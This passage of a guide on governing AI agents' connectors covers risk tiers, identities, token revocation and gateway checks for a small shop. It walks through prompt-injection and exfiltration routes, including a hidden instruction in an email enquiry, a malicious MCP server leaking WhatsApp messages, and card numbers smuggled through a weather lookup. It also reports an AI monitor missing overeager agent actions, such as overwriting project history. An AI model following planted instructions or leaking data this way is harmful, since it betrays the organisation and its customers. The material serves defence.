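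OpenAI's reviewers compare labels with tools' behaviour at least some of the time. OpenAI lists wrong or missing labels as a common cause of rejection. *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer's post on its community forum, quotes a message saying that a tool's annotations did not seem to match its behaviour. OpenAI wanted a justification for each annotation. The post doesn't show how many wrong labels reviewers miss.

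Even honest developers can find it hard to choose the right label. In another thread, *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, a developer's tool produced a link to a checkout page. A forum member, not OpenAI, advised marking the tool read-only because it created and changed no data. That advice is defensible, since the customer still has to pay, but a company that wants to control purchases might prefer to treat the link as the first step of a purchase.

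An organisation can check important labels itself by calling the tool in a test account and comparing the records before and after. This will expose a "read-only" tool that writes by mistake, but it will miss a server that matches its label during the test and not afterwards. An organisation that needs a guarantee therefore has to remove the permission or block the network route.

### Scoring five connectors

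Suppose the online shop is considering five connectors and scores each from 0 to 3 on four dimensions, using a scale invented for this example.

| Score | Data sensitivity | Effect | Irreversibility | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Public | Changes nothing | Nothing to undo | None of the shop's people or records |
| 1 | Routine personal details | Saves a note or draft | The shop can undo it quickly | One person or record per call |
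| 2 | Confidential | Changes records or sends messages | The shop can correct it but not erase it | Many people or records |
| 3 | Regulated, or very damaging if leaked | Moves money or deletes data | Only an outsider can put it right, if anyone can | The whole company or the public |

The shop then needs a rule for turning the four scores into a tier. It could average them, with a result below 1 as low, 1 to 2 as moderate and above 2 as high. Or it could use the highest score, with 0 or 1 as low, 2 as moderate and 3 as high.

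| Connector | Data | Effect | Irreversibility | Reach | Average | Maximum | Tier by average | Tier by maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather lookup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low | Low |
| Shared drive (search and read) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Moderate | Moderate |
| Email (read and answer customer enquiries) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Moderate | Moderate |
| Accounting (read accounts and add entries) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 2 | Moderate | Moderate |
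| Refunds | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Moderate | High |

The two rules give the same result for everything except refunds. Under the average, the shop would give refunds the same controls as a connector that can only read files, because the low scores for data and reach cancel out the high ones. But refunded money is no easier to recover when the customer data involved is just an ordinary name and address.

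The average also depends on how many dimensions the shop includes. If it added two more on which refunds score 0, the average would fall from 2 to about 1.3, though the refunds would be no safer. With twelve dimensions scored from 1 to 3, as in the TrustX scheme, an agent with one 3 and eleven 1s averages 1.17. Liu and colleagues' example is a tool that helps people make decisions using regulated data. It averages 1.42, below the 1.5 that would otherwise mark medium risk, but a single 3 for data puts it in the high tier.

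Using the maximum has a drawback too, because each extra dimension is another way to reach the top tier. Suppose a connector has a 10% chance of scoring 3 on any one dimension, independently of the others. With four dimensions, about 34% of connectors would be high risk. With twelve, about 72% would be, too many for the tier to help anyone decide where to look first. Real scores tend to rise together, so the actual share would be lower, but it would still grow as dimensions were added.

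Liu and colleagues consider the objection that their rule is too strict and could discourage useful tools. They reply that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards. They also say high-risk agents may need the board's approval. Their reply is convincing if the top tier leads to particular safeguards, but less so if it leads to a long wait for that approval. The shop would do best to use the maximum with only a few dimensions, each one where a score of 3 would justify strict controls by itself.

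The score should also reflect which tools the shop enables. If the agent could look up charges but not issue refunds, the last row would become 1, 0, 0, 1 and the connector would be low risk. Two companies can therefore correctly put the same product in different tiers.

### Two moderate connectors can be high risk together

The shared drive and the email connector are both moderate in the table. The drive connector can read confidential files but cannot send them to anyone. The email connector can write to strangers but has access only to the enquiries inbox. (A connector to an employee's whole mailbox would deserve a higher score, because it completes the lethal trifecta by itself.)

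If the shop gives one agent both connectors, the agent has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. A stranger can then send an enquiry with a hidden instruction to find the supplier price list and attach it to the reply. Scored as a single connector, the pair would get 2 for data, 2 for effect, 3 for irreversibility and 2 for reach, which makes it high risk. Irreversibility rises because the shop cannot retrieve a file from a stranger's computer.

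No formula could have derived this from the two separate rows. Taking the higher score in each column gives 2, 2, 2 and 2, which is still moderate. The TrustX framework has the same weakness when several agents work together. It assigns the group the highest tier of any member, so two medium-risk agents are still rated medium even if one reads secrets and the other writes to the public.

The NSA describes an experiment in which researchers demonstrated this kind of interaction. They connected a malicious server to a client that also had a trusted WhatsApp connector, and the text of the server's tool descriptions led the client to expose WhatsApp messages without the user's approval. Reviewing the WhatsApp connector alone would not have revealed the danger. Khoo and colleagues list such interactions among the risks that remain after an organisation has applied its controls.

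Reviewing every combination by hand soon becomes impractical. Five connectors make 10 pairs, but 40 make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. It is easier to record which parts of the lethal trifecta each connector supplies. For 40 connectors this takes 120 yes-or-no answers, and software can then flag any agent whose connectors together supply all three parts. The shop could split the flagged agent's work between two agents that cannot exchange files, remove one of the connectors or require a person's approval.

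MCP's open-world annotation gives some indication of untrusted content and outward channels, but none of its four current annotations identifies private data. In March 2026 the project had five open proposals for new annotations or related features, including one on trust and sensitivity that GitHub and OpenAI co-wrote. Until clients support something like this, an organisation will have to keep its own list.

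A client could also apply the rule while the agent is working, by treating the session as tainted once the agent has read an outsider's text and then blocking any tool that could send data out. This is less restrictive than banning the pair, because the agent can use both connectors until it reads such text. But an email agent opens messages from outsiders almost immediately, so for the shop the result would be nearly the same as a ban.

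### How a read-only tool can leak data

Even a connector's read actions can leak information, because the request itself can carry it out of the company, as with web search. ChatGPT administrators can choose to enable an app's new read actions automatically while holding back its new write actions. That protects the records in the connected service but does not prevent this kind of leak.

According to OpenAI's whitepaper, a connected app receives only the information in the request that ChatGPT generates for the task. But ChatGPT may use its memory of the user to write that request. Suppose an employee asks for a lawyer with experience of disputes over late deliveries, and the agent adds the supplier's name to make the search more precise. The search company now has evidence of a dispute the shop may have wanted to keep quiet, even though nobody attacked the agent and the tool was correctly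 labelled read-only.

An attacker can use the same route deliberately. The weather lookup scored 0 on everything, but it takes a city name as input. If that field accepts any text, a manipulated agent can enter a customer's card number instead. The lookup fails, no record changes, and whoever runs the weather server can read the number in its log.

The shop could restrict the field to a list of 1,000 cities. An agent could then no longer send the card number directly, but it could still encode the number as a sequence of cities. Six lookups allow 1,000⁶ (10¹⁸) sequences, more than enough to represent every 16-digit number. The attacker would have to see the requests and get the agent to follow the code correctly, so this is far harder than typing the number into an open field. Limiting the number of lookups would also slow the attack.

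The weather lookup should therefore score zero throughout only if the shop trusts the company that receives the requests, or if the agent has nothing private to send. MCP's annotations can mark a tool as both read-only and open-world, so a reviewer who checks only the read-only label will miss the warning in the open-world one. Anyone approving a read tool should find out who receives the request and whether its inputs accept free text. A search of the shop's own files on its own server raises much less concern than a search of the web.

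The NSA recommends a filter on outgoing traffic that permits only specific addresses and methods of access. The filter stops an agent from contacting unapproved servers, but it is weaker against leaks through an approved service, because those requests go to a permitted address and may look like any other lookup.

### What should stay unconnected

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Vendors also sell connectors for much more sensitive tasks. OpenAI, for example, offers a plugin that connects ChatGPT to patients' charts in Epic, a health records system.

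The agencies are cautious because agents inherit the weaknesses of language models, and every tool or data source gives an attacker another way in. The security products and standards for agents are also immature, and controls designed for people do not always work for software that acts on its own. Agents may behave in ways their developers did not expect, so the risk is hard to assess fully before deployment. The agencies suggest that organisations consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value.

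OpenAI's case rests on controls. An administrator can limit which employees use an app and what the app can do, and the permissions in the connected service still apply. OpenAI keeps credentials out of the text the model reads, so an attacker is less likely to extract them through prompt injection. Another argument for connecting sensitive systems is that much valuable work takes place in them. For example, an assistant is of little use for summarising a patient's chart if it cannot open the chart.

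OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards do not eliminate prompt injection or the risks from third parties. When administrators enable an app in a healthcare workspace, they may have to accept a warning about protected health information. Accepting the warning does not authorise the app to process that information, so the hospital still has to determine whether the app may legally do so.

The two sides also have different interests. Vendors earn money when customers connect more systems. The agencies are responsible for national security and write partly for governments and operators of critical infrastructure, for whom a failure could be disastrous. They are not affected when a small shop does its paperwork by hand. The shop can reasonably accept more risk than a power company, although its agents have the same weaknesses that worry the agencies.

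The main disagreement is over whether controls can make a sensitive task safe enough. Stanford takes a middle position, allowing high-risk systems, including ones that support decisions on financial aid, but requiring human oversight, an annual review and a tested way to shut them off. Settling the disagreement would require loss figures from similar organisations with and without sensitive connectors. Without such figures, an organisation is better off judging a connector by the worst thing it could do than by how well the agent usually performs.

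On that basis, a connector should be excluded if one wrong call could cause a loss that the organisation can't repair or bear, and nothing outside the model limits the damage. The shop would exclude a tool that can delete the only copy of its accounts. It would also exclude one that can change the bank details it uses to pay suppliers, because a single altered record could redirect months of payments. By the same test, an agent that reads strangers' messages and can reply to them should not have access to regulated data.

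An agent that is refused a tool can sometimes still do part of the task. The shop's agent could find the charge, compare it with the order and draft the refund, and an employee could then check the details and issue it from Stripe's website. Each refund would take the employee a little longer, but the agent would no longer need the only connector in the shop's table that scores a 3.

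## Granting, reviewing and withdrawing access

Once an organisation decides to allow a connector, it must choose which account the agent will use. That account determines what the agent can reach and whose name appears in the service's records.

### Whose identity the agent uses

Suppose the online shop wants an agent to read orders in its customer database. The agent can use the account of the employee who is talking to it, a service account that several agents share, or an account of its own. (A service account belongs to a program instead of a person.)

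An agent is easiest to set up when it uses an employee's account. The employee signs in and accepts a consent page, and the agent can then reach no more than the employee can. But most employees can open far more than any single task requires. If the shop's owner asks an agent to find one delivery note in the shared drive, the agent may also have access to the payroll folder. If the agent opens a file, the service may record it under the owner's name, and an investigator can't tell which of them opened it unless the log also identifies the application.

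A shared service account suits work that runs overnight, when nobody is signed in. But the account must have every permission that any of its agents needs. If one agent reads orders, another edits customer records and a third issues refunds, each of them can do all three, and the log records them all under the same name. Employees can also use such an agent to do things their own permissions don't allow. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

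The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own keys or certificates. The organisation keeps a registry of approved agents and their roles, refuses any agent or key not listed there, and regularly compares the registry with the agents that are actually running. It can then identify from the log which agent acted, and shut out one agent without stopping the others. The agent's identity still doesn't reveal who gave the instruction, so the application has to record that separately.

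An agent with its own identity can also become a confused deputy, using its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. For example, a warehouse worker who may only read orders could ask the shop's agent to issue a refund. To prevent this, the gateway or the service has to check both the worker's and the agent's permissions, and allow only what both may do. The agent's token does not identify the worker, so the shop's software must pass along the worker's identity in a form the service can trust.

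| Identity | What the agent can reach | What the service's log shows | Withdrawing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's | Up to everything the employee can open, within the granted scopes | The employee, and perhaps the application | Affects one employee's agent |
| Shared service account | Everything any of the agents needs | One name for all the agents | Stops all the agents |
| The agent's own | What the organisation grants that agent | The agent, but not the person behind the request | Stops one agent |

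An employee's own account, with narrow permissions, is usually adequate for an assistant that only that employee uses. An agent that works unattended should have its own account. A shared account is the worst choice for both permissions and records, though some services may offer nothing else.

MCP lets a client act for a user or on its own behalf, but its treatment of agent identity is unfinished. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity among the topics that have only recently matured enough to become priorities.

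### How scopes become too broad

Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are meant to apply it through OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program act in a service without being given the user's password. When a client first contacts a server without a token, the server should reply with the scopes, or permissions, that the request needs, and the client should ask for those. If the server doesn't name any, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list. That list is meant to cover only basic functions, but the server's developer writes it, and a careless developer can cause every client to request too much access.

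Model Context Protocol (2025) added an option for the client to send the user back to the consent page if a later task needs a scope the agent lacks. This is better than asking for every scope at the start, because the user sees each request when a task needs it.

The procedure also lets permissions accumulate. When a client requests a new scope, it combines that scope with those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. Suppose the shop's agent begins with "files:read", requests "files:write" to correct one invoice, and later requests "mail:send". The resulting token has all three scopes, even if the agent never edits another file. The procedure has no step for dropping a scope, so somebody has to look for unused scopes and replace the grant with a narrower one.

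A scope can also be too broad because it allows a kind of action without limiting what the action applies to. In the GitHub case from the last section, the user gave the connector blanket permission to act on their behalf. The NSA contrasts this with permissions for particular repositories or operations. If a service offers only broad scopes, the organisation can limit what they reach by creating an account for the agent and inviting it to just the repositories or folders it needs.

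An attacker may also be able to exploit a consent that the user gave earlier. Some MCP servers sit between many clients and another company's service, and present themselves to that service under a single name. Model Context Protocol describes how this can go wrong:

1. A user approves the server once, and the other company's site leaves a cookie in the browser so that it won't have to ask again.
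2. An attacker registers a client with the server and sends the user a link.
3. The user clicks. The site finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
4. The server sends the resulting authorisation code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token.

To prevent this, the server must keep its own record of which clients each user has approved. Before it forwards a request from a new client, it must show the user a page with the client's name, the permissions requested and the address that will receive the credentials. An organisation that buys a connector from an intermediary should ask whether the server does this.

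### How long tokens last and who stores them

A stolen access token works for whoever presents it, so the service should issue access tokens that expire soon. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens but doesn't specify a lifetime in minutes. When an access token expires, the client can present a refresh token, a second credential used only to get new access tokens.

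Refresh tokens need more protection because they last longer. Some clients, such as an app on an employee's laptop, cannot reliably keep a secret, so the server that issues their tokens must replace the refresh token each time the client uses it. If a thief copies one, either the thief or the real client will eventually present a token that the server has already replaced, which reveals that two parties hold it.

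Giving tokens a short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen one, but software acts quickly. At one request per second, a thief with ten minutes left on a token can send 600 requests. Narrow scopes and rate limits are therefore still necessary.

MCP requires clients and servers to store tokens securely, and it forbids putting access tokens in web addresses, which often end up in logs. Under the OpenPort gateway specification, the server keeps only a hash of each agent's key, according to Zhu and colleagues. The server can use the hash to check a key, but someone who steals the hash can't recover the key from it. Hashing protects only the server's copy. The client needs the real key to make requests, so it should keep the key in encrypted storage, away from the model's context and the source code.

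The Model Context Protocol (MCP) applies its authorisation procedure only to servers that a client contacts over the web. A server running on the employee's own computer usually communicates with the client directly, and MCP specifies that it should take its credentials from the computer's environment instead. In practice, these credentials are often long-lived keys in a settings file. An organisation could therefore enforce strict token rules for its web connectors and still have long-lived keys on dozens of laptops.

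The agent's vendor may store the token, rather than the organisation itself. Salesloft, a software company, sold businesses a website chat agent called Drift, which held tokens for their accounts in services such as Salesforce, a customer database. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. The tokens were valid and belonged to an integration the customers had approved, so the attackers did not have to trick a language model or learn any customer's password.

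A customer could have protected its own passwords perfectly and still lost data in this breach, but it could control how much data it exposed to Drift. A chat agent that books sales meetings may need to create a contact, but it probably doesn't need to download every support case. Some services can also restrict the network addresses from which they accept an integration's token, which makes a stolen token harder to use.

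### Hiding tools the agent may not use

An agent doesn't need to know about tools it has no permission to call. In OpenPort, the list of tools depends on what the agent may do at that moment. Zhu and colleagues define the tools visible to an integration *a* as:

VisibleTools(*a*) = { *t* ∈ *T* : ReqScopes(*t*) ⊆ Scopes(*a*) and PolicyAllows(*a*, *t*) }

A tool appears on the agent's list only if the integration holds every scope the tool requires and no policy forbids it. For example, if a shop grants its refund agent only the scopes "charges:read" and "refunds:draft", and has a policy against bulk exports, the list excludes any tool that requires another scope or exports data in bulk.

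| Tool | Required scopes | Scopes granted? | Policy allows it? | Visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a charge | charges:read | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Draft a refund | charges:read, refunds:draft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Issue a refund | charges:read, refunds:write | No | Yes | No |
| Export all charges | charges:read | Yes | No | No |

The last row shows why scopes aren't enough on their own. Exporting every charge requires the same scope as finding one, so only the policy can allow one and block the other. A policy is also easier to change in an emergency. The shop could suspend refund drafting for an afternoon without asking anyone to sign in again.

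Hiding a tool makes the model less likely to choose it by mistake or try it because of planted text. It doesn't stop an attacker who already knows the tool's name, so the server must also check permission when the call arrives. OpenPort requires this check and denies any request that isn't explicitly allowed.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a weaker version of the rule. A server may limit its list to the tools that the caller's scopes cover, but doesn't have to. A client may also keep a copy of the list for a period the server suggests, which is five minutes in one of the specification's examples, so a withdrawn tool could stay on the model's list for a while. This does no harm if the server refuses calls to that tool.

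OpenPort proposes a specification and tests whether its reference implementation follows it. Those tests can't show whether companies that adopt OpenPort have fewer incidents. The visibility rule also depends on an administrator granting sensible scopes. If the shop had granted "refunds:write", the rule would have displayed the refund tool, as designed.

### What the NSA found missing from MCP

Four of the criticisms of MCP that the NSA published in May 2026 concern access. The latest version of MCP at the time dated from November 2025. Authorisation was optional, and the agency reported that many implementations omitted authentication. Software had no standard way to exchange role-based permissions, which an organisation attaches to a job such as "refund clerk" instead of to each person. The specification didn't require tokens to be handled in any particular way from issue to revocation.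 A server that a user had already approved could often gain new capabilities or access to new data without the user approving the change.

MCP released a new version in July, which changed some of this.

| Gap the NSA found | What the July 2026 version provides | Closed? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation is optional | It remains optional | No |
| No exchange of role-based permissions | Servers may match the tool list to the caller's scopes; an optional extension lets a company manage access centrally | Partly |
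| No required token lifecycle | Secure storage is mandatory, as is replacing refresh tokens for clients that can't keep a secret; short lifetimes are only recommended | Partly |
| Approved servers can change without fresh consent | Servers should notify clients that ask for notices of changes to the tool list; clients need not ask the user again | No |

The NSA may have been slightly too harsh about tokens. The July version's list of changes includes nothing on token lifetimes or refresh tokens, so at least some of MCP's rules on them probably existed when the agency wrote its criticism. But MCP's security rules for authorisation still don't cover revocation, so an organisation has to find out from each service how quickly it cancels a token.

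The extension for companies could matter most in practice. According to Model Context Protocol's *21 posts tagged mcp* (2026), it is now stable and works through the company's identity provider, the system employees use to sign in to their applications. An administrator decides who gets which servers, and these are already connected when employees first log in. This should make it easier to remove access when someone changes jobs. But employees no longer see a consent page for each application, so an administrator's mistake could affect every employee before anyone can object.

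Other changes address smaller problems. The NSA noted that MCP did not define how to tie a session to an identity. MCP no longer uses sessions, and every web request must include the token where authorisation is in use. Model Context Protocol (2026) also reports that clients are no longer allowed to reuse credentials from one authorisation server with another.

A new specification doesn't update the servers already in use. The NSA recommends that organisations scan their networks for MCP servers that accept requests without a login or that someone installed without approval. Organisations should repeat these scans regularly, because developers can set up a server in minutes and servers may change the network port they use.

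### Connectors that change after approval

In the WhatsApp experiment from the last section, the malicious server showed a harmless tool description when the user installed it. It switched to the harmful description only after the second use. A reviewer who read the description on installation day, or even tried the tool once, would have found nothing wrong.

Most changes are innocent and come from software companies adding features to their connectors. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that 931 of 2,517 connectors (37%) changed over six weeks, from mid-May to the end of June 2026. Their developers added 1,686 tools, rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions and changed which inputs 664 tools accept. Twenty-one connectors that had been read-only gained tools that can create, edit or delete content.

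Dropbox changed in several ways at once:

| Dropbox connector | Start of study | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 8 | 24 |
| Tools that can write | 3 | 10 |
| Tools marked destructive | 0 | 4 |
| Permission scopes | 0 | 8 |
| Gives the model general instructions | No | Yes |

A company that approved the Dropbox connector in May as a limited file-lookup tool would have been relying on an outdated description by July. Over the same period, Slack's connector grew from 14 tools to 32 and from 1 scope to 34.

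PromptArmor sells connector monitoring, so it benefits if customers find these numbers alarming. The "every nine minutes" figure in the title combines changes across both catalogues, and the firm appears to count each new tool separately. For instance, the security company Zscaler added 122 tools on one day and had 185 changes in total. The share of connectors that changed is far more useful to a customer.

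PromptArmor describes the 2,517 connectors as already live, but it counted 1,442 across the two catalogues at the start and 2,468 at the end, and it doesn't explain the difference. If the 2,517 include connectors added partway through, those had less time to change, and the rate among older connectors could be well above 37%.

Some changes were also less serious than they sound. The study found that 283 connectors began giving the model general instructions, but ChatGPT had only just introduced the field for them, so many developers were just adopting a new feature. Twelve tools went from read-only to write-capable, but in some cases the developer may only have corrected a wrong label. An agent also can't necessarily use a new tool in a catalogue, since the customer's token may lack the scope or an administrator may have blocked the tool.

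The general instructions still deserve attention because they can affect what the agent does outside the connector. For example, the Aleph connector includes an instruction to submit feedback whenever a tool returns misleading or incomplete results. This is a reasonable way to find faults, but the feedback could include confidential data the user was working on.

The NSA's findings support PromptArmor's point that approved servers can change without review, and MCP explicitly allows a server's tool list to change. Neither source gives a rate of change to compare with PromptArmor's. An organisation can measure its own rate by saving its connectors' tool lists and comparing them with the live lists six weeks later.

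### What administrators can set

Whether a new tool reaches employees depends partly on the AI application. PromptArmor has compared the settings in the main products.

| Product | Turning connectors on or off | Controlling individual tools | Tools that the vendor adds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | For each app, with access by role | Allow all actions, only read actions, or a custom selection | With a custom selection: enable all, enable only read actions, or disable all |
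| Claude | For each connector | Always allow, require approval, or block | No separate setting listed |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | For each source, with a staged rollout to chosen users | None listed | None listed |

For connectors that change often, ChatGPT's option to disable new actions is the most valuable of these settings. An administrator who had selected it for Dropbox in May would have blocked the new write tools without having to notice them. But the option applies only with a custom selection, which some apps don't offer. PromptArmor also doesn't mention an equivalent for existing tools whose descriptions or inputs change.

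Claude offers finer control over a tool that someone has already reviewed, because it can let an employee use the tool with approval instead of blocking it. According to PromptArmor, this setting is in Claude's "Customize" menu, separate from the organisation's settings. An administrator should therefore test whether a block applies to every employee or only to the person who sets it, and what permission a newly added tool receives.

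Copilot's staged rollout lets a company try a source with ten people before giving it to a thousand, the gradual approach that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. It doesn't help if the source changes after the rollout.

Defaults matter because many administrators never change them. Apps are enabled by default on ChatGPT's Business plan, while on the Enterprise and Edu plans an administrator has to turn on each one. A small company without a security team is therefore more likely to have connectors that nobody reviewed. Vendors often revise their settings menus, so an administrator should confirm each setting with a test account.

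### A review procedure

The evidence above suggests a procedure that a small organisation could follow with a spreadsheet and a simple script:

1. Record what the reviewer approved. The record needs the agent's identity, its scopes, the server's address and the complete text of every tool's name, description and inputs. It should also name an owner and a date when the approval expires.
2. Block everything else by default. The application's settings can do this in some products, and a gateway can do it for the rest by refusing any tool that isn't in the record.
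3. Fetch the live tool list every day and compare it with the record. MCP's change notices can prompt an earlier check, but they report only that the list has changed, and the client has to fetch the new list to find out how.
4. Review each difference before allowing it, and update the record.
5. Test that withdrawing access works before the connector goes into use, and repeat the test when the approval comes up for renewal.

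The record has to contain the full descriptions because the WhatsApp server changed only its tool's description, which a script comparing names would have missed. Comparing descriptions will still miss a server that changes its behaviour but not its text, so the organisation also needs narrow scopes and checks on individual calls.

Reviewers don't need to give every difference the same attention.

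| What changed | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|
| New read tool | Check who receives the request and whether it accepts free text |
| New write or destructive tool | Score the connector again, since its sensitivity tier may have risen |
| More scopes | Refuse them unless a current task needs them |
| New description or general instructions | Read the text for anything that affects other tools, then repeat the tests |
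| New inputs | Find out what extra information the agent would send |
| New server address | Confirm who runs it and where it processes data |

If a company's 40 connectors changed at the average rate in PromptArmor's figures, the company would have about 27 new tools, 18 rewritten descriptions and 11 changed sets of inputs to review in six weeks. That is roughly nine items a week, which one person could manage.

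Popular connectors change much more, however. PromptArmor counted 122 changes for Slack, 87 for Dropbox and 64 for QuickBooks, an accounting product, across ChatGPT and Claude. A company that used just those three in both applications would have had up to 273 changes to review. It would probably do better to keep most new tools blocked until an employee asked for one. This is less convenient for employees, but it limits reviews to tools that somebody wants.

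The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to approve specific versions of tools as well as the tools themselves. An organisation can do this for a server it runs, because its staff decide when to install updates. It's harder with a vendor-hosted connector, since the vendor can change the software for every customer at once. But an organisation that keeps an old version must also install security fixes for it, and the NSA warns that developers have stopped maintaining many popular MCP servers. For a small shop, a hosted connector with new tools blocked is usually the safer choice.

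An agent should have no part in approving its own permissions, because an attacker who manipulates it could have it approve the tool the attacker needs. The agencies recommend prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges and putting an expiry time on any permission that one agent passes to another.

### Withdrawing access

An organisation should withdraw access when an employee leaves, when it retires an agent, or when a connector changes in a way nobody can explain. It must also be able to do so within minutes if it suspects that someone has stolen a token.

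Turning off a connector in the AI application stops the application from using it, but the token may remain valid at the service, and anyone who has stolen a copy could still use it. The administrator should therefore also cancel the grant in the service's own settings. If an intermediary such as Composio holds the token, the administrator has to remove it there too.

Even then, cancellation can take time. Some servers check each token with the issuer as it arrives, so they detect a cancellation immediately. Others check only the token's digital signature and expiry time, which is faster but means that a cancelled token keeps working until it expires. If a token lasts an hour, a thief could keep using it for almost an hour after the administrator cancels it. OpenPort avoids this delay by requiring revocation to take effect immediately on every part of the service. Zhu and colleagues also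 require the gateway to log each refusal with a standard reason, so investigators can see whether anyone is still trying to use the old credential.

An organisation can find out how a service behaves by testing it with an account that contains no real data:

1. Connect the agent and make a harmless call, such as reading a sample file.
2. Cancel the grant and note the time.
3. Repeat the same call with the same token, once a minute, until the service refuses it.
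4. Try to obtain a new access token with the refresh token.
5. Look for the refusals in the log, and check that the organisation's other agents still work.

If the third step takes an hour, the organisation knows to plan for an hour of damage and can ask the vendor for shorter-lived tokens. If the fourth step succeeds, the agent can still renew its access, so the cancellation has failed. The fifth step shows whether agents share a credential that someone believed was separate.

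In the Drift breach, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the app's tokens on 20 August 2025, after the attackers had exported the data. A customer could have cancelled its own grant earlier, but only if it had noticed the exports. The attackers had also searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud access keys, which kept working after the Drift tokens stopped. An organisation that withdraws access after a theft therefore also has to find out what data the agent could read and replace any credentials in that data.

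## Approving, limiting or blocking individual actions

Permission to issue refunds also lets an agent issue incorrect ones. To catch those, an organisation has to check each tool call after the model chooses it and before the service carries it out. Fixed rules, another model or a person can do the checking, and a gateway between the agent and its connectors is a convenient place to combine these checks.

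### One call through a gateway

Pan and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy*, describe a gateway on a commercial platform for running chains of stores. If the online shop had one like it, a proposed refund of $48 for order 1042 would go through these steps:

1. The gateway checks the format of the inputs. A refund needs a charge identifier and an amount, so a call without an amount stops here. The NSA recommends checking the expected range too, which would catch a refund of $4,800 at a shop that sells nothing above $200.
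2. It checks permission against the rights of the employee who made the request, so a warehouse worker can't use the agent to issue refunds.
3. It checks the boundary. Pan and Hou's platform serves many companies, each with its own brands and branches, and the gateway refuses any call that crosses from one to another, whatever the model wrote.
4. It scores the risk. If the score is medium or high, the call waits for a person. The gateway saves the waiting call, so a restart neither loses it nor lets it through.
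5. It looks for a duplicate, in case an earlier attempt has already gone through.
6. It sends the call to Stripe and writes the result to a log.

The risk score needs the most thought. Pan and Hou publish a formula for deciding how much review a whole task should get:

*R* = 0.35 × operation + 0.25 × objects + 0.25 × crossing + 0.15 × failures

The four terms, each scored from 0 to 1, stand for the type of operation, the number of records affected, whether the task crosses an organisational boundary, and how often similar tasks failed in the past 30 days. A single write counts as 0.3 for the operation, so one refund scores about 0.11, well below the 0.25 at which the lowest band ends. A refund of $48,000 would score the same, because the formula has no term for money or for whether anyone can undo the action. A shop using the formula would have to add terms for both. Pan and Hou report that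 matching review to risk was as safe as fully reviewing every task and cut model costs by 58%, but they were measuring their own product.

To catch duplicates, the gateway usually attaches a key to each intended action and refuses a second call with the same key. If the key consists of the order number and the amount, the gateway will block a legitimate second refund of $10 on the same order. If every call gets a new key, a model that tries again after a lost connection will refund the customer twice. Pan and Hou tie the key to the task, which handles retries within one request but would not catch two employees who each ask for the same refund.

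An agent that can run code on an open network can usually reach a service without going through a gateway, so Pan and Hou's claim that bypassing their gateway is "architecturally impossible" holds only if the agent has no other route. Podala Narasimha therefore removes the agent's network route to the systems it manages and has those systems enforce the important rules themselves, so that the rules also apply to someone with a stolen token. An organisation can't install its own rules inside an outside service such as Stripe, so it depends more on the gateway there. The NSA warns that security proxies that understand MCP are still limited and immature.

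### Fixed rules and model judgements

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and persuasion can't change it. But it covers only the cases its author thought of. Podala Narasimha's examples forbid agents to delete a running application or to reduce its number of copies to zero, yet the second rule would let an agent cut fifty copies to one, which could be nearly as harmful. A rule also checks only the call itself, so one that caps refunds at $100 will allow a $48 refund to the wrong customer.

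Another model can compare an agent's tool call with what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company does this in its coding agent. Fixed rules first allow read-only tools and edits to files inside the project. For almost everything else, including calls to outside connectors, a classifier model decides whether to block the action. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking, and then reasons more slowly about any action it flagged.

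| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the system bearable to use but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions that Anthropic's own agents attempted at work, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, an employee who writes "sort out this complaint" may or may not have authorised a refund.

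Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Text planted in a customer's complaint therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a manipulated agent can't use its explanations to persuade it. Without the tool results, however, the classifier can't determine whether a charge number came from Stripe or the agent made it up.

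Models are also unreliable at sorting tools in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model read tools' descriptions and decide which ones spend, send, delete and so on. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, the model's labels let through 14% of the tools the rule should have blocked. The model's action labels for five of ten deliberately difficult tools changed from one run to the next.

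Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) suggest using fixed rules for clearly forbidden actions and a model for ambiguous ones in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*. They haven't tested the combination, but it is sensible as long as the model can't allow an action that a rule has refused. In the shop, a rule would refuse any refund larger than the original charge, and a model would check for refunds that nobody seems to have requested.

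### Which actions need a person

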